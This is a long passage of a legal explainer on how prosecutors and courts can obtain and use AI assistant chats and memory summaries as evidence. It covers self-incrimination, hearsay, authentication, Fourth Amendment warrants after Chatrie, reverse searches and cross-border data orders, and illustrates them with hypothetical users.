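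If a grand jury subpoenas Tom's chats about money, he can't object that they contain a confession, because he typed them voluntarily. But he may be able to object to the *act of production*, because by handing over the chats he would admit that they exist, that he has them, and that he believes they are the ones the subpoena describes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production* explains that the Fifth Amendment privilege can cover such an act when it is personal, compelled, incriminating and testimonial.

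The objection fails if these facts are a "foregone conclusion". In *Fisher*, the government already knew about the workpapers, so the taxpayers would have added "little or nothing" to its information by surrendering them. *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) fell outside this rule. Webster Hubbell, a former Justice Department official, had handed over thousands of pages under a grant of immunity, and prosecutors used them to charge him with new crimes. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Supreme Court threw out the charges because the government had no prior, independent knowledge of the documents. Prosecutors could learn from a bank statement showing monthly payments to OpenAI that Tom has an account, but not that he discussed hidden money there.

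None of this helps Tom if the prosecutors go to the provider. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), the tax authorities demanded a taxpayer's records from the accountant who held them. The Supreme Court found no Fifth Amendment violation, because the government had not compelled the taxpayer to do anything. Tom isn't compelled to do anything either when an AI company hands over his chats, though the government must still satisfy the rules on searches and warrants. His papers would be safer with a lawyer, because *Fisher* held that a lawyer who received a document in order to give legal advice can refuse to produce it if the client could lawfully have refused.

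The Fifth Amendment matters more when the record is on a locked device. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three programs that run AI models on a person's own computer and recovered users' prompts as plain text. If Tom used one of these programs, the lock on his laptop might be the investigators' main obstacle. Telling them the passcode would be testimony because it would reveal something he knows. Courts disagree about whether a judge can order him to unlock the laptop.

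New Jersey's highest court allowed such an order in 2020 if prosecutors could already show that the suspect knew the passcode. Indiana's highest court refused one the same year because the state could not show that it knew which files were on the phone. Indiana's approach protects an assistant's memory much better, since prosecutors can usually prove that a suspect knows the passcode to their own device. Federal appeals courts also disagree about fingerprints. One compared a forced thumbprint in 2024 to a blood test, which is not testimony, while another held in 2025 that unlocking a phone this way is testimony. In England, police with the right authorisation can order a suspect to disclose a passcode, and refusing is a crime.

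### Is a memory the user's own statement?

Suppose the prosecutors obtain Tom's assistant memory and find the entry "user is hiding money from his wife". They want the jury to conclude that he was hiding it from his creditors too. Tom may have typed "I'm hiding money from my wife", and the system saved the remark. He may have typed that he had moved his savings to an account she didn't know about, and the system paraphrased him. Or he may only have asked whether banks post statements to customers' homes, and the system inferred that he was hiding money from his wife.

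*Hearsay* is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker. The federal definition, which Indiana University reproduces, counts only a person's assertions as statements, and most states have similar rules.

The hearsay rule doesn't stop Tom's opponent from using words he typed himself. It has an exception for an opposing party's own statements, because a party doesn't need the chance to question himself. But the exception doesn't let Tom use his own chats in his favour, such as one saying he had nothing to hide. Ruth would have the same trouble using her chats to prove that the landlord's threats caused her panic attacks. A separate exception, for a person's present physical or mental state, would probably let her use a message saying that her heart was racing at that moment.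 It would not cover her account of last week's attack.

Witnesses outside the dispute now have more reason to worry about their chats. Suppose Ruth's neighbour testifies that the building was dry, but she had earlier told her own assistant that water was running down the wall. Previously, a federal jury could normally use that message only to decide whether to believe the neighbour, because she hadn't written it under oath. An amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress in April removed the oath requirement from 1 December, so the jury can now treat the message as proof of the leak.

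If the system paraphrased Tom, the entry contains his statement in the software's words. Courts face a similar problem when an interpreter translates a suspect's answers. Some treat the translation as the suspect's own words if the interpreter was competent and had no reason to mislead. A memory system changes the meaning more than a good interpreter does. Tom wrote that his wife didn't know about the account, but the entry's word "hiding" implies a motive he didn't state, and he might have been saving for a surprise.

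The prosecutors should therefore have to show the jury the transcript. Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally requires a party who wants to prove a document's contents to produce the original, and the memory entry is not the original of Tom's message. If the transcript no longer exists, a judge can accept other evidence of its contents, unless the prosecutors lost or destroyed it in bad faith.

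They might also argue that Tom accepted the paraphrase. The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* includes a rule that treats a statement a party "adopted or believed to be true" as his own. If Tom opened his memory page, corrected the name of his bank and left the next line alone, a jury could see this as agreement. His silence would not show agreement if the page never displayed the entry, and the audit by Jarin and colleagues found that memory pages often omit what the products have stored.

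If the system guessed, neither Tom nor anyone else made the statement, so the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 2015 about map coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, takes a similar view of AI output in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Furman argues that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

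Oddly, the least trustworthy version of the entry escapes the rule against untested claims. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) say that courts should consider a witness's perception, memory and narration. A guess about Tom can go wrong in all three, because the system may misread what he typed, lose the details and summarise the rest badly.

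Tom's lawyer could still ask the judge to exclude the guess under Rule 403, which applies when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the value of the evidence. English criminal law has a more specific rule. If a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, a party can't use the output to prove a fact without proving that the information was accurate. This would help Tom only a little, because his question about bank statements may have been genuine, and the mistake would lie in the software's inference from it.

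### A genuine entry can still be false

Before the jury can see the entry, the prosecutors must *authenticate* it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. The provider can certify that the entry came from Tom's account. Login times and details that only Tom would know can help show that he was the one typing, though this is harder if his family shares the laptop. A screenshot from an angry relative deserves more suspicion than the provider's copy, because almost anyone can edit a screenshot.

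Furman's committee has drafted a further rule for AI fakes. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would have to offer some evidence, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not to be authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes. The rule would not help Tom dispute a mistaken guess in his assistant's memory, because the entry is authentic in the sense that the assistant did write it.

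*Proposed Rule 707* deals with whether AI evidence is reliable. The committee published it for comment in August 2025 and has since revised it. The revised draft applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same evidence from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show, ordinarily through an expert, that the output rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

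The draft probably would not cover Tom's own words or a simple paraphrase, because an ordinary witness can report what somebody said. A guess that he is hiding money is borderline, because a friend could reach that conclusion from his behaviour, but so could an accountant using professional methods. The draft would apply more clearly to a statement in Ruth's summary that she had a panic disorder, because a court would normally want an expert to make that diagnosis.

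Under the committee's notes, judges would ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A memory summary that the software rewrites every few days would often do badly on these questions. According to the notes, if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the method unreliable, unless an expert can point to evidence such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

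But Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it, and the revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed. LCJ, a group of corporations and defence lawyers, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

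### How memories go wrong

For now, lawyers will have to use the facts of the case to challenge a doubtful memory. Tom may have asked about the account for his brother, or his teenage son may have used his login. He may have been writing a crime story or playing a character in a companion app. A seven-word memory entry may leave out this context, though the transcript would probably show it.

The assistant may also have suggested the idea to Tom. If it asked whether he was afraid his wife would find the account, and he replied that he supposed so, the system could record that he was hiding money. Courts restrict leading questions when lawyers examine their own witnesses because people tend to accept what a question suggests. The opposing lawyer can object to such a question in court, but no one would have been there to object to the assistant's.

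Some entries may not depend on anything the user said. Feng and colleagues found that the companion app Miru tells its model that a long absence may signal coldness, and adjusts its estimate of the user's mood as the absence continues. If Tom spent two weeks in hospital, a system like this might record him as growing distant. A lawyer could then present the record as evidence of his state of mind.

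Facts also go out of date. Tom may have told his wife about the money in April, while an entry from March still says he is hiding it. Two of the projects that Feng and colleagues examined, GAIA and pulse, keep old facts alongside the current ones. This could help Tom if the entries have dates, because a jury could see that the situation changed. Another assistant, Sentient, has a background process that merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. This may improve the assistant, but it could also remove the inconsistency that Tom's lawyer needs as evidence that the record is unreliable.

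Human diarists can rewrite their records too. Packwood's secretary typed his diary from tapes, and a U.S. Senate report says that he took some of the tapes back and later confirmed to her that he had changed them. She had noticed the changes, and the judge had the tapes and transcripts placed in the court's custody. When software revises a memory summary, there may be nobody who notices the change.

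The surviving entries may also be a distorted sample. Ombre Brain, a memory component in the same study, gradually archives memories unless they are important, emotionally intense or frequently recalled. Such a system might keep Tom's panic about money one night and archive the many dull conversations in which he paid his bills. If the system wrongly records that Tom is hiding money, its later replies may treat this as fact, and new entries may repeat it. Five matching entries could then look like independent evidence even though they all came from one mistake.

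### Keeping statements apart from guesses

Some systems try to separate what users say from what the software concludes. GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence about the user and excludes the assistant's claims, so that its guesses aren't later treated as facts. It also stores temporary states separately and lets them expire. Most of the AI companions that Feng and colleagues examined were less careful. Miru stores the model's impressions of the user, and Psycheros has a model choose which moments to keep based on their emotional tone. But N.E.K.O, another companion, keeps only conversations in which the user took part and records the user's corrections.

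GAIA's rule would stop a pure guess from entering Tom's record, but perhaps not his half-hearted answer to a leading question, since he did say it. Feng and colleagues found that these projects enforced some limits through code and others only through instructions, which a model can fail to follow.

The most useful design for a court would give each entry its date, a link to the original messages, any earlier versions, and a label marking it as a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference. A judge could then admit Tom's own words, make the prosecutors produce the transcript behind a paraphrase, and keep an unsupported inference from the jury. Investigators could still use that inference as a lead. Tom might not welcome such a record, because it would also make a true entry much harder for him to explain away.

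## When can the government demand one person's assistant memory?

American investigators usually need a warrant to read one person's chats, whether they search the person's phone or get the chats from the provider. But as of May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided whether the Constitution protects chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). A Supreme Court ruling in June made it much more likely that the Constitution does protect them.

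The constitutional question matters because the Stored Communications Act lets the government use weaker demands to get some older chats, and the Act may not cover AI providers at all. If investigators violate only the Act, a user may be able to sue, but a court will not exclude the evidence for that reason. Tom, the shopkeeper whom prosecutors suspect of hiding $40,000, would need to rely on the Fourth Amendment to keep his chats from a jury.

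### Bank records and dialled numbers

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has counted any government intrusion on privacy as a search if society considers it reasonable to expect that privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally can't reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company.

The doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no protected privacy interest in these records because he had given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. By doing so, he had taken the risk that a bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police had the phone company record the numbers dialled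 by a robber who had been making threatening calls to his victim. The Court applied the same reasoning because he knew the company needed the numbers to connect his calls.

If the doctrine applied fully to chatbots, the Constitution would not require prosecutors to get a warrant for anything Tom typed. He typed it voluntarily, and the company's software had to process it to reply. But the *Smith* Court stressed that the recording device did not capture what anyone said on the phone. Tom's login times are much more like the dialled numbers in that case than his messages are.

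### Email, phones and location

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that fraud investigators should have obtained a warrant before getting the contents of about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider. The court compared email to letters and phone calls. People have a right to privacy in both, even though a postal worker could open a letter and a phone company could listen to a call. Warshak still couldn't keep the emails out of evidence, because the investigators had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act.

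The court distinguished *Miller* partly because the bank received the customer's records for its own use, while Warshak's internet provider only carried his messages to other people. That distinction could hurt Tom, whose provider receives and answers his messages. The court also warned that a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by saying it would audit, inspect and monitor their email.

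In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. San Diego police had arrested David Riley after a traffic stop, looked through his phone, and found photographs that helped connect him to a shooting. Officers can normally search what an arrested person is carrying without a warrant, but the Court treated phones differently because they hold so much personal information. If police arrest Tom, the arrest alone doesn't allow them to open the assistant on his phone.

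*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended that concern to records that a company holds. Investigators had obtained records of which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to during a series of robberies, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held that seven days of these records were enough to require a warrant, because they revealed too much about a person's life and people could hardly avoid creating them. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

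### The robbery in Midlothian

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage suggested he had been talking on a phone. The police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first produced anonymous data for 19 users, then more data for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

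In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search when they obtained data from Google's Location History. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six.

The government argued that two hours of location data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that the Fourth Amendment applies no matter how much data the police obtain. The government also said that Chatrie had voluntarily turned the service on, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on without explaining how precise the records would be. More importantly, she rejected a test that would protect some apps and features but not others. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves choosing to use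 some service, and she wrote that they don't lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

She also gave a reason for protection that had not applied in *Carpenter*. Few people know about a phone company's mast records, but Google's users could view and edit their Location History, which she compared to a personal journal. She thought it resembled emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably consider their own even when Google stores them.

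Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property. Google's terms referred to the data as "your" information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch concluded that the data still belonged to Chatrie, much as a car still belongs to its owner after a valet takes the keys, and was one of the "effects" the Fourth Amendment protects.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought Location History was no different from a detailed record of trips that a customer lets a travel agency keep for its own business, which a grand jury could traditionally subpoena without conducting a search. He also thought the majority had left courts unable to tell which company records now required a warrant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

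The ruling may not help Chatrie. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and that court may again find that the police acted in good faith. If it does, prosecutors could still use the location data and the evidence it led to, which Alito suggested might include nearly $100,000 in cash and a confession.

### Do the same reasons protect a chat?

Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls *Chatrie* a modest extension of *Carpenter* and Alito's warnings overblown. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, WilmerHale, which filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, sees wider implications. It predicts that courts will be more likely to protect stored material if users treat it as their own or if it reveals their personal activities.

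Tom's transcripts seem to qualify on both grounds. He can reread, export and delete them, and five years of questions about money reveal more about him than two hours of movements. Prosecutors would need a warrant even for one evening's chats.

They could reply that Tom sent his words to the company's own system to get an answer, as Miller gave cheques to his bank to get them paid, rather than merely storing them with the company. Alito wrote that the third-party doctrine clearly covers Google searches and that the new ruling did not appear to change this. A search is probably the closest thing to a chatbot prompt.

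But Kagan asked whether users had shared their information in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. Tom wanted an answer from the software, and probably didn't want anyone at OpenAI to read his question. On the better reading, her opinion therefore protects his chats, but not necessarily his payment records or login times, which are still similar to the records in *Miller* and *Smith*.

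A provider's design could still affect the result. Before the decision, a panel of privacy lawyers quoted by Perkins Coie warned that courts might consider how a chatbot collects, stores and shares what people write. A service whose employees regularly read chats looks more like the bank in Miller than one whose employees can't. But Kagan's opinion gives courts a reason to put little weight on such details. If protection depended on them, neither users nor the police could know in advance which combinations of settings the Constitution protected.

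Kagan's comparison with a personal journal is a poor fit for the software's inferences about Tom. If his memory summary includes an inference that he is hiding money, the provider's system wrote it, and he may never have seen it. But phone companies also created the records in *Carpenter* for their own purposes, and the Court protected those records because of what they revealed.

Gorsuch's property-based approach might protect inferences less than transcripts. Tom has a good claim to own his transcripts, but a weaker one to a profile that he can't see, edit or export. The government might therefore need a warrant for what Tom wrote but not for what the company concluded from it. That would be strange, because the conclusions could reveal as much about him as the conversations.

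### Why users lost in the copyright case

In the January 2026 ruling on the 20 million ChatGPT logs, the court counted against users the fact that they had voluntarily given their words to the company. Judge Rakoff did the same when he used that ruling in *Heppner*. This reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine, so prosecutors may quote it.

But the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and the publishers are private litigants using civil discovery. They also did not need to know whose chats they were reading, whereas a prosecutor who wants Tom's chats needs to know they are his and may use them to send him to prison.

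A privacy interest too weak to prevent disclosure under a protective order can still be strong enough to require a warrant. *Heppner* doesn't contradict this, because FBI agents had a warrant when they seized Heppner's documents, and Rakoff was deciding whether a privilege covered them. Both rulings came before Kagan rejected the government's argument that Location History users had voluntarily given up their privacy.

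### From a preservation letter to a gag order

Suppose prosecutors learn from a bank statement that Tom pays for ChatGPT. They may first send OpenAI a *preservation letter*, which doesn't need a judge's approval. It requires OpenAI to keep a copy of the records it already has while prosecutors seek permission to read them. Under OpenAI's published policy on government requests (2026), the company keeps the copy for up to 90 days, and prosecutors can extend this by another 90.

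The letter could be especially important for a memory summary, because once OpenAI preserves a copy, Tom can't remove entries from that copy and the software can't revise it. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California held that preserving an account's contents was not a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, partly because the user could still access the account.

Prosecutors can then use a subpoena to get Tom's account details, including his name, email address and payment information. OpenAI requires a warrant for the chats, so prosecutors must show a judge probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a particular crime. Tom's monthly payment wouldn't be enough, because millions of people pay for ChatGPT. It would probably be enough if Tom had texted his brother that he had asked the chatbot how to hide the money.

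OpenAI asks investigators to identify the account, the types of records they want and the dates those records cover. Dated transcripts are easier to filter this way than a memory summary. If the warrant covers the six months before Tom's bankruptcy, a summary from those months may still describe an illness or an affair from four years earlier. A judge could limit the warrant to entries that came from chats within the period, if the provider can trace each entry to its source.

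Memory summaries also fit awkwardly into the companies' definitions. OpenAI describes content as text or files that go into or come out of its services, and Anthropic gives prompts and responses as examples. A hidden summary may not fit either description. But the Act defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a description of what Tom said should count as contents. A provider that treated it as an account record would give investigators the gist of his chats with only a subpoena or a court order.

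Some assistants also connect to other services. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a meeting where Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said that such tools may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. Investigators can get this material from the AI company only if the company kept it in a form it can link to a user. If it did, a broad warrant for Tom's assistant could produce copies of his emails without a request to his email provider. Judges should therefore ask what a connected assistant contains before they approve a warrant for the whole account.

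The Act doesn't require the government to tell Tom about a warrant served on OpenAI, so he would have to rely on the company to tell him. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger. Anthropic makes a similar promise and encourages agencies to ask the customer directly for the data where possible. Prosecutors are unlikely to ask a suspect who might delete the data.

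They can also ask a court for a *gag order*, which forbids the provider to tell the user about the demand. The court must have reason to believe that telling the user would lead to harm such as violence, flight or the destruction of evidence. Under a 2017 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should normally ask for an order lasting no more than a year. OpenAI says it notifies the user once an order expires.

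Ruth can object before her landlord reads anything, but Tom may not learn of the search until prosecutors charge him. He can then only ask the court to exclude what they found.

### What the companies' counts leave out

OpenAI received eight government requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to *Trust & transparency*, a page of statistics on its website. ChatGPT gained many users in those two years, but the requests rose about eighteenfold, faster than the number of users. The company's figures for 2024, late 2025 and early 2026 also show a steep rise in requests for account details.

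| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests | Content requests that led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 6, covering 11 accounts |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 10, covering 17 accounts |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 62, covering 84 accounts |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not stated |

These numbers are small for such a widely used service. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 83% of content requests and 65% of requests for account details, but for only one of ten emergency requests. It had also disclosed data for most requests a year earlier. The 2026 figures cover only requests received, so they don't show whether the company became stricter as requests increased.

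The counts also don't show how much the government obtained about each person, because a request for one evening's chats and a request for five years of them each count once. OpenAI's tables don't list requests by country or crime, or show how many users were notified and how many gag orders prevented notice. They also leave out chats, such as Heppner's, that police found on a suspect's own devices.

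Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported no requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received twenty requests for account details and disclosed data in response to seven. Unlike OpenAI, it counts preservation requests, and it received seven, covering 29 accounts.

### National security demands

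The government has separate powers for national security investigations. An FBI official can use a *national security letter* to find out who holds an account without a judge's approval, but not to read the chats. To read them, investigators can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To target a person in the United States, they generally must convince a special court that there is probable cause to believe the person is working for a foreign power. The court meets in secret, and the target usually never learns of the order.

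American law lets companies publish the number of these demands only as a range. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses a narrower range, which it must wait longer to publish, and reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024. Because both ranges start at zero, either company may have received none.

Apple reported between 500 and 999 foreign-intelligence demands for content in the first half of 2025, covering at least 75,500 accounts. OpenAI's reported maximum was 249 accounts, which suggests that intelligence agencies were using chatbot records far less, at least through formal demands to the company.

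### When the suspect agrees

Police don't need a warrant if the user agrees to a search. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 case in which police suspected a university student in Missouri of vandalising parked cars and seized his phone as evidence. The officers said he gave them his passcode and permission to search it. They found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

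His consent made most of the protections in *Riley* and *Chatrie* irrelevant. The officers didn't have to show probable cause to search the phone or go to OpenAI, which might have notified him. The search would not appear in OpenAI's statistics.

Consent has to be voluntary, which courts judge from all the circumstances. But under *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), police don't have to tell people that they may refuse. A frightened nineteen-year-old may not realise that he can say no, or that he can agree to show only his photos.

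Permission to search a phone extends only as far as a reasonable person would understand it to. It probably covers chats that an officer can see by opening an app. It's less likely to let the officer download years of history from the provider's servers or question the assistant about its user. Memory pages omit so much that an officer who questions the assistant may learn far more than the suspect expected. Police who want to question the assistant should get a warrant or explicit permission.

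Someone else may also be able to consent to a search. Ruth exported her chats to a laptop she shares with her husband. He can probably let the police search its files if they both use them freely, but probably not the archive if she keeps it behind a password he doesn't know.

### Requests across borders

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad. Congress settled the matter with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to disclose data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it keeps the data. An AI company under American jurisdiction therefore can't avoid a warrant by moving a user's chats to a server in Ireland.

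The Act also allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022. Since OpenAI's American company serves British users, British police investigating a serious crime could ask a judge in England to order it to disclose the chats of a teacher there. They can't use the agreement to target Ruth, because it doesn't allow orders that target American citizens or people in the United States. Police from countries without an agreement usually have to ask the American government for help, which can take months.

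OpenAI has a different arrangement for users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area, who are served by OpenAI Ireland. Irish police need a judge-authorised order. OpenAI expects police from other countries to go through official channels between governments, but it may accept a foreign order that is consistent with Irish, EU and human rights law.

American prosecutors might not accept that route for a French user's chats. If OpenAI's American company controls the Irish company's records, prosecutors could argue that the CLOUD Act lets them serve a warrant in the United States. OpenAI could answer that EU data protection law restricts disclosures to foreign authorities unless an international agreement covers them. The CLOUD Act's special procedure for such conflicts applies only when the other country has an agreement with the United States. Otherwise, an American judge would have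 to weigh the two countries' interests under older case law.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from 18 August 2026, provides a faster route within Europe. It lets a court in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for contents must come from a judge, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. If the suspect lives or the crime took place outside the issuing state, the issuing authority must also notify the provider's host country, which can refuse on limited grounds. OpenAI wrote its policy before the regulation applied, so its general instruction to use government channels would no longer be enough for orders the regulation covers.

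A chatbot may not be covered, however. The regulation covers communication services and companies that manage internet addresses. It also covers other online services if they let users communicate with each other, or if they store or process data for users and storage is a "defining component" of the service. The provider of a chatbot that forgets each conversation could argue persuasively that storage is incidental. Ruth's assistant has kept five years of chats and uses them to answer her, so the provider of a similar service in Europe would find that much harder to argue.

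## Can the state search everyone's conversations, or learn of them from the company?

American courts have let police use warrants to find out who searched Google for a particular address. The courts have not decided whether police can search everyone's chatbot conversations in the same way. A company can also report a user without waiting for a demand. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence, and its reports have led to arrests in Florida and Brazil.

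A *reverse search* is a demand that a company search all its users' records to find unknown people who match a description. Suppose a man in Ohio dies of thallium poisoning and the police have no suspect. They ask a judge to order an AI provider to name every user who asked about thallium in the week before he fell ill. The list may include the killer, but it may also include many chemistry students and Ruth, whose class was reading an Agatha Christie novel in which the murderer uses thallium.

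Unlike a warrant for Tom's chats, which starts with a suspect, this one starts with a word, and the provider has to search every user's records for it.

### Searching for a word

The leading case began with a fire that killed five people in a Denver house in August 2020. A neighbour's camera had recorded three masked figures, but after two months and at least 23 warrants the police had no suspects. They guessed that the arsonists had looked up the address, and asked Google who had searched for it in the fifteen days before the fire.

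Google refused the first warrant because it required names immediately, and the second because it required two days of location data for each account. Google complied with a third, which covered only device identifiers and internet addresses. The search found 61 queries from eight accounts, and five of those accounts were in Colorado. The police obtained those five people's names with another warrant and ruled out two of them, leaving three, including Gavin Seymour.

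In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history, even when only an IP address identifies the person. Because search histories also involve freedom of expression, the court said that constitutional limits must be applied with "scrupulous exactitude". It found that the warrant described precisely enough what Google should search and hand over. It assumed, without deciding, that the police needed probable cause for each individual. The court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, and said its ruling "neither condones nor condemns" such warrants in future.

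Justice Monica Márquez dissented, objecting that the warrant let police "rummage through the private search histories of a billion individuals", according to the Denver Gazette. The police saw only eight accounts, so "rummage" overstates what officers did. But Google had to check everyone else's records to find those eight, and the police had no reason to suspect those other people.

Pennsylvania's highest court was less protective in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). Police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address that week. Someone had looked up the address twice, a few hours before the attack. Police traced the searches to John Kurtz through his internet address, and DNA from a cigarette he threw away matched the attacker's. For The Defense's *Searching Can Get You Searched* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the search being "unprotected",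 meaning that Kurtz had done nothing special to hide it. Only three of the seven justices took that view of privacy. Casemine's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* analyses the opinion of Chief Justice Debra Todd, one of three others who upheld the warrant because they thought the police had probable cause.

*Chatrie*, decided six months after *Kurtz*, makes the view of privacy in *Kurtz* harder to defend. But the US Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether each step of the *Chatrie* warrant had probable cause and described its target with *particularity*, meaning precisely enough to limit the search. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the ruling also leaves open whether police may search for people by what they did or typed.

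Whether the thallium demand succeeds depends on what the police must have probable cause to believe. If they need probable cause to suspect each person they identify, the demand fails, because asking about thallium doesn't make someone a likely murderer. If they need only show that the killer's question is probably in the records, it might succeed, although the killer could have used another chatbot or a library book.

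The number of people a search would match should matter too. Few people outside a family look up a particular house, but thousands may ask about a poison in a week. A judge could first order the provider to report only how many accounts match, and refuse to go further if the count is 40,000. To get a name, the police should have to offer another fact linking that person to the victim.

### A warrant that began with prompts

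The 2025 Homeland Security warrant, the first publicly known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, was a narrow reverse search. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material when the man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies.

According to heise online's *Precedent*, the case came from Maine. The prompts were harmless. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another produced a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in Donald Trump's style. The government asked OpenAI for information about the person who wrote them, including his other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses linked to his account, and his payment data. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

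Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited. It covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, distinctive replies, and the agent had good evidence that the account's owner ran the sites. The warrant was therefore very unlikely to expose an innocent person.

But if OpenAI can find one account from its prompts, it can probably list everyone who typed a given phrase. Its policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which the thallium demand would not do. Google's experience suggests that such a policy may come under pressure. As Pfefferkorn recounts, once Google began complying with warrants for everyone near a crime scene, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed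 how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them. Pfefferkorn also cites law professor Paul Ohm's argument that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches at all.

### Searching for a kind of person

A search for "thallium" finds people who typed the word, but it doesn't distinguish Ruth from a killer, and it misses a user who asked about "the poison in that Christie book". Memory summaries make a different search possible because software has already turned each user's conversations into a description of the person. A provider could have an AI model compare every summary with a profile such as "resents a wealthy relative and knows some chemistry", which could find someone who had never mentioned poison. The model would also have far less text to process, since a summary may condense five years of chats into a page.

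The same method could find people who have had an abortion, are in the country illegally or plan to attend a protest. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about such subjects. If the police could search summaries of conversations, they would not have to guess which words people had used.

OpenAI already creates "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that emerge over several conversations. They currently cover self-harm and harm to others, and the company may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The summaries are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, but an investigator looking for potentially dangerous people would very much want to see them.

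A judge should be much more reluctant to approve a search for a trait than a search for a word. A word is either in the record or not, but two models may label the same conversation differently, one as resentment and the other as grief. The warrant's reach would depend on how the software classified people, and the particularity requirement exists to prevent that kind of discretion. Some matches would also rest on mistaken guesses, like the one about Tom hiding money. If the search is for a political or religious belief, the Colorado court's concern about free expression is another reason to refuse.

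### Reports that nobody demanded

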